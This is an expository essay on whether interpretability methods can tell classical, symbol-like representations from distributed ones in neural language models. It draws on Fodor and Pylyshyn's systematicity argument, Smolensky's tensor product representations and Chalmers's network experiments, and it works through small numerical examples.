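# Can interpretability methods tell classical from distributed representations in neural language models?

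## What the question means: systematicity, format and the inside of a language model

Large language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. In the process they learn to handle familiar words in new arrangements. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this ability with the sentences "the octopus ate the fish" and "the fish ate the octopus". A person who understands one understands the other. What has to be true inside a system that can handle both?

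One answer is that the system has separate internal parts for the octopus, the fish and the eating, and can reassemble them with the octopus and the fish in each other's roles. The other is that a pattern of numbers spread over thousands of units can represent both situations without separate parts. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, offers several methods that might decide between the two answers. Whether they can depends on what each answer means, and the two are easy to confuse.

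### Systematicity

The octopus sentences illustrate systematicity, meaning that the ability to represent one thing goes with the ability to represent its structural variants. The term owes its place in the debate to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), an attack on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. The paper compares two ways of knowing a language. Someone who memorises an enormous phrase book can learn any entry without learning the rest, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. Their vocabulary does work like a phrase book, since a speaker can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Systematicity therefore concerns how speakers combine words and does not depend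 on how many words they know.

Vegner and colleagues point out that researchers now use "systematicity" for two different things. Behavioural systematicity is a property of a system's outputs, such as sensible responses to both octopus sentences, and representational systematicity is a property of the internal states that produce those outputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about internal states, but most of the tests in papers that cite them measure outputs.

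A system can behave systematically without representing the parts of a sentence separately. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with exactly four sentences, written aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb in logical notation. If R is "ate" and a and b are the octopus and the fish, the octopus sentences are two of the four. A system could store this language as a lookup table with four unanalysed entries. It would handle every sentence correctly, so its behaviour would be perfectly systematic, but nothing inside it would correspond to the fish. Goodale and Mascarenhas think the table is probably the most efficient way to implement such a small language.

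Nobody could store English as a list of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. But a large system can mix general rules with memorised fragments and shortcuts that happen to suit a particular test, so good performance doesn't settle how the system represents language internally.

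### Constituents, content and format

A constituent is a part of a complex representation that makes its own contribution to what the whole represents. The word "fish" is a constituent of "the octopus ate the fish". Fodor and Pylyshyn require the parts of a meaningful thing to have meaning themselves, which rules out some apparent constituents. Many connectionists of the 1980s treated the concept of a cup as a bundle of features, one of them "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this makes "has a handle" part of the definition of a cup, not part of the symbol. Similarly, the phrase "is an unmarried man" is not part of the phrase "is a bachelor", although the two mean the same.

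The format of an internal state is how it encodes its content. "12", "XII" and the binary numeral "1100" have the same content in three formats. Multiplying by ten only adds a zero to the first, but means rewriting the other two. Thoughts also have both content and format. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that classicists and connectionists can both accept that the thought "P and Q" has the thought "P" as a part, and still disagree about whether the mental state that encodes it has parts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) separates the question of which concepts a model encodes from the question of what structure or geometry it uses to encode them. The dispute between classical and distributed representation is about the second question.

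In a classical representation, the constituents are themselves present whenever the whole is, as words are in a written sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe two machines that infer "A" from "A&B". One writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears there, it writes "P". The other is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". On the tape, the token of "A&B" contains a token of "A". In the network, only the label "A&B" has "A" as a part; the node itself does not, and erasing the labels would not change how the network runs.

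A distributed representation spreads each item over many units, and each unit helps encode many items. In a small example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), "dogs" has the code [2.0, −0.3], "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], and a system encodes "dogs jump" as their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Both numbers in the sum depend on both words. Addition ignores order, so this scheme would give the two octopus sentences exactly the same code. A system that distinguishes them must do more than add the codes of their words.

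Classical and distributed representations are not strict opposites, because distributed vectors might realise a symbol structure. Suppose we code the octopus as 3 and the fish as 1, and write the eater first and the eaten second. "The octopus ate the fish" becomes [3, 1], and "the fish ate the octopus" becomes [1, 3]. Each animal has its own slot, much as in a written sentence. If we replace each pair with its sum and difference, we get [4, 2] and [4, −2]. Each number now depends on both animals, but no information is lost, because half the sum of the two new numbers is the eater and half their difference is the eaten. McCoy and colleagues make the same point with pairs of letters. Stretching, rotating and shifting a space of codes hides its organisation from a human reader, but a neural network can easily undo the change. They hypothesise that ordinary networks arrive at codes of this general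 sort, built by combining a vector for each element with a vector for its position.

People can disagree about whether [4, 2] is a classical representation. One could hold that [3, 1] is the real format and the mixing is a detail of the hardware, or that the octopus is no longer there and can only be recovered. Fodor and Pylyshyn readily grant that a network can implement a classical system, that is, realise it exactly, as hardware realises a program. Some connectionists, including Paul Smolensky, wanted their models to do more than implement one. According to the philosopher Murat Aydede, they hold that their models have a combinatorial syntax but do not get it by concatenation (setting symbols side by side), and so do not merely implement a classical system. The two camps can therefore agree on everything that can be read out of a vector and still classify it differently, which is the main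 reason the question is hard.

### Tokens, layers, vectors and directions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes them through a stack of layers, and at every layer it has one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Between layers, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so each token's vector comes to depend on the words before it. Zhang and McCoy therefore use the vector at the full stop as a summary of the preceding sentence.

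*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the architecture compositional because it breaks the input into token vectors and combines them over many layers. The models have parts in this sense, but that does not settle whether the vector at the full stop has a representation of the fish as a constituent.

Single numbers in these vectors seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look at directions. A direction is a fixed way of weighting the numbers. In the toy code, "half the first plus half the second" is a direction, and a vector's position along it gives the eater. Several directions together span a subspace, as two directions span a plane in ordinary space. Much interpretability work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features in linear subspaces of their vectors.

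One method that recurs throughout the experiments is the probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property, such as the subject of the sentence, from a network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the vectors very probably contain that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn against concluding more than that. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word.

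In a causal intervention, researchers change an internal state and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the toy code, this would mean changing [4, 2] to [4, −2] and seeing whether the rest of the system now treats the fish as the eater. McCoy and colleagues did something similar to a real model. In its representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective position to the object's, and the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

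### Four questions a method might answer

Claims about structure inside a language model run together at least four questions, and an experiment that answers one may leave the others untouched.

1. Presence: does the internal state encode any structure at all, beyond which words occur?
2. Identity: which structure does it encode?
3. Format: how does the state encode that structure?
4. Use: does the model rely on it when it produces its output?

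Whether a model appears to represent a structure at all can depend on which part of the model one examines. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied how four models represent the doer of an action and the one it is done to. The overall similarity between a model's representations of two sentences reflected their syntax but not whether the same party was the doer in both, whereas human similarity judgments did reflect who the doer was. The study also found little sign of the roles in any subset of the hidden units. Some attention heads, however, captured the roles robustly and independently of syntax, so a study of the hidden units alone would have reported that the structure was missing.

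Several structures can fit the same sentences, which makes it hard to tell which one a model encodes. In "the octopus ate the fish", the octopus is the first noun, the grammatical subject and the eater, so a state that encodes any one of these roles will look like a state that encodes the others. "The fish was eaten by the octopus" separates the eater from the other two, because the fish is now the first noun and subject while the octopus is still the eater. Zhang and McCoy built their English sentences on the fixed template "the … will … the …" so that they could be fairly confident about what the vectors encode and concentrate on how they encode it. In that template the subject is always the first noun, so success with the label "subject" does not show that the model distinguishes subjects from first nouns.

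A system could represent the octopus sentences in at least four formats. It might have an unrelated code for each whole sentence. It might have a vector for "fish as subject" and another, unrelated one for "fish as object", and add up whichever apply. It might combine a single vector for the fish with a vector for the role, by a rule that works for every noun. Or it might keep the words in separate slots, as the tape machine does. All four distinguish the two sentences, and a probe could learn to name the eater from any of them if its training covered enough cases. But the formats differ greatly in how many codes or vectors they need. With a thousand nouns, one verb and two roles, a system would need a million whole-sentence codes, two thousand noun-and-role vectors, or a thousand and two separate noun and role vectors. Zhang and McCoy doubt that language models have a separate concept for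 every pairing of a word with a grammatical slot, because natural language would require far too many. That argument doesn't help decide between the last two formats, which is where classical and distributed theorists disagree.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical only if it contains symbolic expressions and its operation depends on their structure. The second condition matters because networks can contain information that they don't use. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The task required the transformer to recombine hidden variables. The researchers could decode those variables from its internal activity, but it still failed on problems unlike those in its training. It succeeded only after they added another network that received the decoded variables explicitly as input.

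## The classical view: systematic thought needs symbols with real parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to show that people and animals think in a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine as words do. They call a theory of the mind classical if it holds that mental representations have constituent structure and that mental processes respond to that structure.

An older argument for the same conclusion started from productivity. A speaker with finite resources can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and so must build their meanings out of parts. Connectionists could deny that this ability is unlimited. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leaders of the movement, pointed out that people can hardly process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn disagreed, since people easily follow the long chain of clauses in the nursery rhyme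 about the house that Jack built. But they chose not to rely on unlimited capacities, because they could reach the same conclusion from systematicity, using short, ordinary sentences.

### The 1988 argument

1. Cognitive capacities come in structurally related clusters. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John, and nobody's mind consists of seventy-four unrelated thoughts.
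2. A theory of the mind has to explain the clusters.
3. Symbols with parts, together with processes sensitive to those parts, explain them. The two thoughts about John and the girl have the same constituents, and each constituent means the same in both.
4. A connectionist network has no such structure. Its nodes (units or groups of units that stand for something) affect one another, and that is the only relation between them. A node for one thought can exist without a node for the other.
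5. Someone can wire up a network so that it runs a structured symbol system. The symbol system then explains the clusters, and the network only implements it.
6. So connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or offers no alternative to the classical theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the argument to reasoning too. Someone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from a sentence that lists John among three or four people. A classical machine handles all these cases with one operation that detaches a part from a conjunction. If each conjunction instead had its own node, a mind could draw the inference from premises with three or five parts but not from those with two, four or six. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that such a network treats thoughts as items on a list, which can contain any collection of items.

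Making features more specific doesn't obviously help. One proposal in the connectionist literature represented "John loves Mary" by three features: John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that John-as-subject and John-as-object have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels, so the scheme doesn't explain why a mind with one should have the other. The scheme also can't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both switch on the same features. Even more specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would separate the two beliefs, but the system would then need about as many features as there are sentences.

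Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argued that connectionists also use structure. They pointed to numerous attempts to represent structured objects in neural networks and concluded that structure can't be the main point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention one such attempt, BoltzCONS, in which David Touretzky used a network to build stacks and other standard tools of the programming language Lisp. They regard it as an implementation of a symbol system. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which structured networks count as implementations of a symbol system and which count as alternatives to one.

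The argument is also stronger for some networks than for others. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, accepts it for networks where a single unit stands for a whole thought, but finds only one sentence, in a footnote, that extends it to distributed patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn rightly argue that spreading a node over many neurons gives it physical parts without giving it meaningful ones, but this doesn't show that distributed patterns can't have meaningful structure. Unlike single units, patterns can overlap in orderly ways. Those in the toy octopus code do, since the same calculation recovers the eater from all of them.

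### When a part counts as present

Smolensky replied to the 1988 paper with vectors that encode words and their positions without keeping the words separate. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered him in a 1990 paper that proposed a stricter test. One symbol is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. Philosophers call the occurrence of a symbol its "tokening", which is unrelated to the tokens of a language model.

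The word "fish" passes the 1990 test because writing "the octopus ate the fish" requires writing "fish". The toy code passes only before the mixing. When the eater and the eaten have separate slots, as in [3, 1], the octopus's 3 is present whenever the pair is. After the mixing, the state is [4, 2], and the 3 appears only if something computes half the sum of 4 and 2, so by the 1990 test the octopus is not a part of that state.

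A symbol's parts need not be next to each other in space. Lormand notes that the words of a spoken sentence are parts in time, while those of a written sentence are parts in space. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow any physical relation to join two symbols, provided that the relation that joins "A" to "B" also joins "A&B" to "C". But the relation must hold between the physical states for "A" and "B", so both states have to exist.

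Fodor and McLaughlin insisted on this because a part that doesn't occur can't cause anything. On the classical explanation, the two octopus thoughts have related effects because the same symbols occur in both and cause those effects. If the state is [4, 2], then the 4 and the 2 are the causes, and the octopus's 3 is only a way of describing those two numbers. An opponent can reply that half the sum is as real a property of the state as either number, and that a later unit that adds its two inputs responds to exactly that property. Intervention experiments bear directly on this disagreement.

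### Possible systematicity and guaranteed systematicity

A connectionist might decide to build only networks that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipate this and reply that stipulating systematicity is not enough. A theory must also specify a mechanism that enforces it, and the only one they know of is classical architecture. In *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, Fernando Martínez-Manrique credits Kenneth Aizawa with distinguishing between exhibiting systematicity, which a model does if it happens to be systematic, and explaining it, which a theory does if its principles make the result necessary. By this standard, finding weights with which a network handles both octopus sentences does little to explain systematicity, since the same network with other weights might handle only one.

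Evolution is one candidate for the missing mechanism. Lormand imagines an insect that can have only four thoughts: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Natural selection could have given it a node for each. But people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person, so it is implausible that they inherit one for each. Learning is another candidate. Fodor and Pylyshyn regard connectionist learning as modelling the statistics of the training examples, and on that view a network's systematicity would depend on which examples it was trained on.

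The demand for necessity is also a problem for classical theories. According to Martínez-Manrique, Aizawa thinks that neither classical nor connectionist models can explain systematicity without additional hypotheses. Suppose, for example, that the rules of a symbol system allow "John" only before a verb and "Mary" only after one. The system can produce "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John", although its symbols have real parts and its processes respond to them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation excludes such systems by assuming that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and that English forms sentences by putting any noun phrase on either side of a verb like "loves". The assumption is reasonable for English, but it isn't part of their definition of a classical architecture.

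Van Gelder and Niklasson (1994), in *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They agree that a classical architecture makes capacities come in clumps. Whether real minds have the same clumps depends on a precise definition of systematicity, which they say nobody had supplied.

Martínez-Manrique grants that classical principles may not strictly entail systematicity, but he finds their explanation much more robust than the connectionist ones. He has a point, at least against networks of unrelated nodes, because the classical theorist needs an assumption about categories that covers every noun, while a theory of unrelated nodes needs a new assumption for each pair of thoughts. But a distributed scheme with one general rule for combining words and positions could assume just as little. Requiring strict entailment doesn't favour either side.

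### How systematic is human thought?

Fodor and Pylyshyn offer little evidence that cognition is systematic, because they think the examples are obvious. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, disputes that even language is systematic. He builds on the philosopher Robert Cummins's definition, under which a language is systematic if expressions of the same linguistic kind can always replace one another without making a sentence ungrammatical. English has many counterexamples. "John put his gear down" and "John stowed his gear" are fine, but "John put his gear" and "John stowed his gear down" are not. Alice can show Martha the book but can't "describe Martha the book". Johnson attributes this roughly to stress, which typically falls on the first syllable of "show" but not of "describe". Even the standard example, swapping lover and beloved, needs some repair when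 the words are pronouns, since "he loves her" becomes "she loves him", not "her loves he".

One could protect the claim by assigning "put" and "stow" to different kinds. But Johnson's definition is equivalent to saying that if one expression fits a context and another doesn't, they differ in kind. Splitting the kinds at every exception therefore makes the claim true by definition and so without content.

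McLaughlin defended the systematicity challenge in 2009. As Martínez-Manrique summarises him, he holds that what needs explaining is a lawful psychological pattern in the relations between thoughts, and that both Johnson and Cummins (who thinks systematicity depends on how one divides up a domain) miss this. This seems right about many of Johnson's verbs. A person who can think of John putting his gear down can also think of him stowing it, whichever sentences with "stow" are grammatical in English. But Johnson maintains that the systematicity of thought has problems analogous to those of language, so McLaughlin's reply moves the dispute to thought without ending it.

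Reasoning provides evidence that doesn't depend on grammar. Modus tollens is the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Van Gelder and Niklasson argue that, because every instance has the same form, anyone with a classical architecture who can draw the inference once should always be able to draw it, apart from limits on resources. They cite a 1983 experiment by Kern, Mirels and Hinshaw, who tested psychologists, biologists and physicists. Only 41% recognised the inference as valid when it used abstract letters, against 69% of another group who saw it in an example about a terrier that likes apples. Among those with some training in logic, the figures were 53% and 91%. Van Gelder and Niklasson advise against putting too much weight on these numbers alone, but many other studies have also found that content matters. In the best known, people choose which cards to turn over to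 check a rule. They do very badly when the rule is about letters and numbers, and often much better when it is about the legal age for drinking beer.

Fodor and Pylyshyn have a general defence against such results. In their view, behaviour comes from symbol manipulation interacting with other causes, such as memory and attention, and performance often improves when people get more time or a pencil and paper. This defence works well for long or convoluted sentences but is less convincing for modus tollens, where the two versions have the same form and much the same length. Connectionists can also use it, blaming a network's lapses on similar interference. In that case, scattered errors by people or networks are weak evidence about the format of the underlying representations.

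The scope of the claim is uncertain too. Fodor and Pylyshyn are "prepared to bet" that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn the reverse, but they acknowledge that this is an empirical question. Antoni Gomila and colleagues think only abilities that depend on acquiring language are systematic. Martínez-Manrique replies that the best explanation of those abilities would still be classical, with language itself as the classical system.

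### What an inspection of a language model should find

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended the classical view in a 2023 case for the language of thought, and Goodale and Mascarenhas argued in 2026 that the systematicity challenge still stands. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about brains and the small networks of the 1980s, but their definition is specific enough to apply to a language model that handles both octopus sentences.

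If the model is classical, some internal state stands for the fish, and that state occurs whenever the state for either sentence does. The relation that joins the fish to its sentence should also join larger pieces, so that "the octopus that ate the fish" combines with "slept" in the same way as "the octopus" does. Later processing should depend on these parts and how they fit together, not on a mechanism that ignores the structure, such as energy minimisation.

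A classical machine must explicitly represent the data its rules work on, but the rules themselves can be part of the wiring. For a program that analyses sentences, the data include a description of each sentence's structure. Failing to find such descriptions in a language model would therefore be evidence against the classical view, but failing to find stored rules of grammar would not.

It also doesn't matter to a classicist that the code for the fish is spread over thousands of numbers. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare the brain with the VAX, a computer of their time. Its circuits are a network of elements that switch at thresholds, but at the level where it processes representations it is a conventional symbol-manipulating machine. If researchers found separable, causally active parts in a language model's vectors, a classicist would likewise call the model a symbol system and the vectors its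 hardware. Lormand distinguishes implementing a language of thought from implementing a particular version that someone has already designed, and he thinks that some connectionist models qualify as new versions.

If researchers find parts in a model, classicists can call it an implementation of a classical system, and if they find none, classicists can look for gaps in its systematicity. A thoroughly systematic model in which the parts of a sentence demonstrably never occur would count against the classical view. But classicists don't agree on what it takes for a part to occur. Lormand, who defends the language of thought, concludes after close analysis that Smolensky's mixed vectors do have symbolic parts, and Fodor and McLaughlin deny it.

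## The distributed view: structure without separately present parts

Smolensky's mixed vectors follow the tensor product representation (TPR), a method he published in 1990 for encoding any structure made of elements in positions as a vector. The mathematics of TPRs specifies when one can recover the elements. The sum-and-difference code for the octopus and the fish is a small example.

### How a tensor product representation works

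A TPR treats a structure as a set of elements, called fillers, each paired with a position, called a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words, and the roles might be subject, verb and object. Encoding takes three steps.

1. Choose a vector f for every filler and a vector r for every role.
2. Bind each filler to its role with the tensor product, written f ⊗ r. This is a grid that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r.
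3. Add up the grids for all the pairs.

Suppose "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and the subject role has [0.8, 0.6]. Their tensor product is a grid with rows [1.6, 1.2] and [−0.24, −0.18]. "Dogs" as an object would give a different grid, because the object role has a different vector. Binding words to roles this way therefore distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", whereas adding the word vectors gives the same sum for both.

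Suppose each filler is a single number, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and a pair of letters has one role for the first letter and one for the second. If the role vectors are [1, 0] and [0, 1], the pair CA becomes 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]. This is concatenation, with each letter in its own slot. If the role vectors are [0.8, 0.6] and [−0.6, 0.8] instead, CA becomes [2.4, 1.8] + [−0.6, 0.8] = [1.8, 2.6], and both numbers depend on both letters.

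| Pair | Plain roles: [1, 0] and [0, 1] | Slanted roles: [0.8, 0.6] and [−0.6, 0.8] |
|---|---|---|
| CA | [3, 1] | [1.8, 2.6] |
| AC | [1, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| BA | [2, 1] | [1, 2] |
| CB | [3, 2] | [1.2, 3.4] |
| BB | [2, 2] | [0.4, 2.8] |

(The 3 in the slanted code for AC is a coincidence. It is 0.6 times A plus 0.8 times C.)

Recovering a filler from the code is called unbinding. Here it means multiplying the code by a role vector, number by number, and adding the results. For the slanted code of CA, the first role gives 1.8 × 0.8 + 2.6 × 0.6 = 3, which is C, and the second gives 1.8 × (−0.6) + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1, which is A. For AC the same calculations give 1 and 3, so unbinding recovers the fillers exactly in both cases.

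The slanted codes are the plain codes rotated by about 37 degrees around the origin. The rotation leaves every distance and angle between codes unchanged, so [3, 1] and [1.8, 2.6] are equally far from the origin. Concatenation is therefore a special case of the TPR where each role vector lines up with its own units. By the 1990 test, C is a part of [3, 1] but not of [1.8, 2.6], so a rotation can change whether a symbol counts as present.

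A later unit in a network can read the first letter from either code, using weights 1 and 0 for the plain code or 0.8 and 0.6 for the slanted one. But the two codes differ physically. If the second unit fails, the plain code becomes [3, 0], which still has the right first letter. The slanted code becomes [1.8, 0], which unbinds to 1.44 and −1.08, so both letters are wrong. Many networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which can treat the two codes differently.

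### Independent roles and the linear transformation

The slanted role vectors could also be used for unbinding because they are at right angles to each other and have length 1. In the octopus code, the roles are [1, 1] for the eater and [1, −1] for the eaten, so the octopus (3) as eater and the fish (1) as eaten give 3 × [1, 1] + 1 × [1, −1] = [4, 2]. These role vectors are longer, so the unbinding vectors have to be shorter. They are [0.5, 0.5] and [0.5, −0.5], which give half the sum and half the difference of the code's two numbers.

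In general, each role needs an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we encode three letters with the roles [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 1]. The third role is the sum of the other two, and the strings AAB and BBA both become [3, 3], so no procedure could tell from the code which string was encoded. Independence requires at least as many dimensions as roles.

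McCoy and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Haley and Smolensky, note that unbinding can still work well when the roles are not strictly independent. If the roles are nearly at right angles, reading the filler in one position also picks up a little of the fillers in the others. Choosing the nearest known filler removes this error if it is small.

McCoy and colleagues use a more flexible version of the formula, W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b. Here Σ adds up the grids, the matrix W mixes the numbers in the summed grid, and the vector b shifts the result. The grid can be large. With 1,000 numbers for each word and ten roles, it has 10,000 numbers, more than twice as many as a Llama 3.1 8B vector. If a whole clause serves as a filler in a larger sentence, the grid for that sentence has 100,000. W can compress the grid to a fixed number of units, but structures that the system needs to distinguish must still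 get different vectors.

The transformation also means that the vectors alone don't determine the roles. The slanted letter code could come from slanted roles with no transformation, or from plain roles and a W that rotates the result. Both produce exactly the same vectors, so no measurement of the vectors could distinguish them. Researchers can still ask which roles a network distinguishes and whether it combines them with fillers by this kind of formula.

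### Two kinds of compositionality

A TPR with slanted roles encodes structure but doesn't contain its constituents the way a written sentence contains words. *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) generalizes this difference. In a concatenative scheme, every complex expression literally contains a token of each of its constituents. A scheme is functionally compositional if there are general, effective and reliable processes for building expressions from their constituents and taking them apart, whether or not the expressions contain the constituents.

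Van Gelder's example is a notation he calls "Godelese", after the logician Kurt Gödel, who assigned a number to every logical formula. Let 3 stand for "not" and 5 for the sentence P. The number for "not P" is then 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers the 3 and the 5 as exponents, but the written numeral contains neither. Van Gelder points out that every written 5 has a flat top and nothing in 1944 does. Its digits, 1, 9 and 4, aren't constituents of "not P".

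Van Gelder considers whether a classicist could accept functional compositionality in the hardware and keep concatenation for a more abstract level of description. He thinks this concedes too much, because the classical explanation of behaviour depends on symbols that are physically present.

Functional compositionality is a weak condition, though. An encrypted copy of a sentence satisfies it, since anyone with the key can reliably encrypt and decrypt, but a system without the key couldn't use the sentence's structure. TPRs satisfy a stronger condition, because unbinding takes a single linear step, which one layer of a network can perform. Van Gelder wrote that connectionists had "scarcely begun" to build processes that are sensitive to such structure. He thought the best argument for the classical approach might be that these processes would prove infeasible for the full complexity of human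 thought.

Lormand grants that the codes van Gelder describes have no symbolic parts, but he argues that a mind using them would still need a language of thought. He imagines clerks who reason by writing sentences on blackboards. When the boards fill up, they store some sentences as unstructured abbreviations, which they have to expand back into sentences before they can draw inferences from them. If the clerks skipped the expansion, Lormand argues, they could no longer apply general rules, such as the rule that someone who wants a thing should look for whatever container holds it. They would need separate information about cups of coffee, bags of tea and so on.

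But some general rules work without expansion. In the octopus code, changing the sign of the second number swaps the eater and the eaten, so [4, 2] becomes [4, −2]. This works for every pair of animals without computing the 3 or the 1. Lormand's argument therefore doesn't cover all codes without separate parts, and a network from 1990 suggests that the exceptions go beyond toy arithmetic.

### Chalmers's network

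*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) describes experiments that Chalmers first published in 1990. They tested whether a network could transform a compressed sentence directly, without first extracting its words. The sentences were active or passive, such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". Five choices each for subject, verb and object gave 125 sentences of each kind.

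Chalmers used two networks. The first was a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a design by Jordan Pollack that compresses tree structures into vectors of fixed size. Each word had a code of 13 numbers. The RAAM took three such codes (39 numbers), passed them through a middle layer of 13 units and learned to reproduce its input. The 13 middle values served as the code for all three items. For sentences with nested phrases, the RAAM fed the code for a phrase back in as one of the three items. Chalmers trained it on all 250 sentences until it could decode every one correctly.

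The second network had 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units. Chalmers trained it on 75 sentence pairs to turn the compressed code of an active sentence into the code of the matching passive sentence, then tested it on the other 50 active sentences. The RAAM decoded all 50 outputs to the correct passive sentence. Turning passive sentences into active ones worked equally well.

A lookup table with 75 entries would have failed on the other 50, so the second network must have learned something general about the codes. Chalmers concludes that a network can use structure that is only implicit in a vector. He also denies that the network implements a classical algorithm, because such an algorithm would first have to extract the words.

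However, the test was easy in some ways, because the RAAM had already seen the test sentences and they were new only to the second network. When Chalmers trained the RAAM on just a sample of the sentences, it generalised only partly to the rest. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a follow-up study, attributes this mainly to the choice of word codes and reports 100% generalisation on Chalmers's original material.

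The choice of sentences also limited how new the test sentences could be. Each name filled a given slot in 25 of the 125 sentences, so a random training set of 75 almost certainly included every name in every slot. The network had to handle new combinations of words, but it had probably already met each word in the same position. Researchers call generalising to new positions strong systematicity. In *Connectionism and Systematicity*, Phillips (1994) argues that the standard feedforward and recurrent networks, as other researchers had used them, couldn't achieve it. He also thinks the contrast between concatenative and functional compositionality isn't the critical issue for systematicity.

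Hammerton (1998), in *Exploiting Holistic Computation*, recreated the experiment with a variant called the Sequential RAAM and found the variant less effective than it had first appeared. Holistic computation means acting on all the constituents of a structure at once, as Chalmers's second network does. Hammerton argues that such computation doesn't require a holistic representation and isn't restricted to connectionist systems. If he is right, finding holistic computation in a language model wouldn't be enough to show that the model is non-classical.

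Chalmers also used his results against Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. He objects that nothing in their argument exempts networks that implement a classical machine, so if it worked, it would show that even those networks can't be systematic, which everyone agrees is false. He compares this to offering a proof that life couldn't have arisen on any planet and, when reminded of Earth, replying that the proof was about all the other planets. Some readers take the argument to be about non-classical systems in general, which does build in the exemption. Chalmers replies that its main premise then assumes the conclusion.

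Like Lormand, Chalmers thinks the argument goes wrong when it moves from single units to distributed patterns, because a distributed pattern need not tie each concept to its own fixed units. In a TPR, a concept's contribution changes with its role. With slanted roles, C adds [2.4, 1.8] to the code when it comes first and [−1.8, 2.4] when it comes second.

Fodor and McLaughlin repeated the demand that a theory guarantee systematicity, and a network like Chalmers's might not have been systematic if it had been wired differently. Chalmers replies that the same is true of a human brain, and that what matters is whether normal development reliably leads to a systematic system. A full connectionist explanation would need to identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and explain how networks come to have that property. He thought connectionists had done only the first. McCoy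 and colleagues' hypothesis that ordinary training leads networks to TPR-like codes would, if correct, partly explain how networks come to have such a property, at least for artificial networks.

*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had a non-classical explanation of systematicity.

### Eliminativism, implementation and limitivism

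Suppose that researchers found TPR-like codes in a network. There are three ways to interpret the relation between the symbolic description and the vectors.

Eliminativists hold that a good theory of how the network works would refer only to units, weights and activity, and that symbols and constituents are at most a convenient summary of its behaviour. Implementationalists hold that the symbolic description is exactly true and that the vectors are the hardware that realises it. Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted that this would be true of any network that succeeds. Limitivism, Smolensky's own position, is that the symbolic description is a good approximation that becomes exact only in an idealised limit, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates relativity. Newtonian mechanics predicts the motion of a cricket ball very well, but its errors grow with speed, and only relativity explains them.

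Imperfect unbinding shows what such an approximation could look like. Suppose the role vectors have length 1 but overlap slightly, so that the dot product of any two is 0.1, and the network unbinds with the role vectors themselves. The first letter of CA then comes out as 3.1, which rounds to C, so the symbolic description is correct. But if the string is an A followed by ten Cs, each C adds 0.1 × 3, and the first letter comes out as 4 instead of 1. The vector description predicts that long strings can cause mistakes and that strings full of Cs cause more of them than strings full of As, while the symbolic description gives no reason to expect either.

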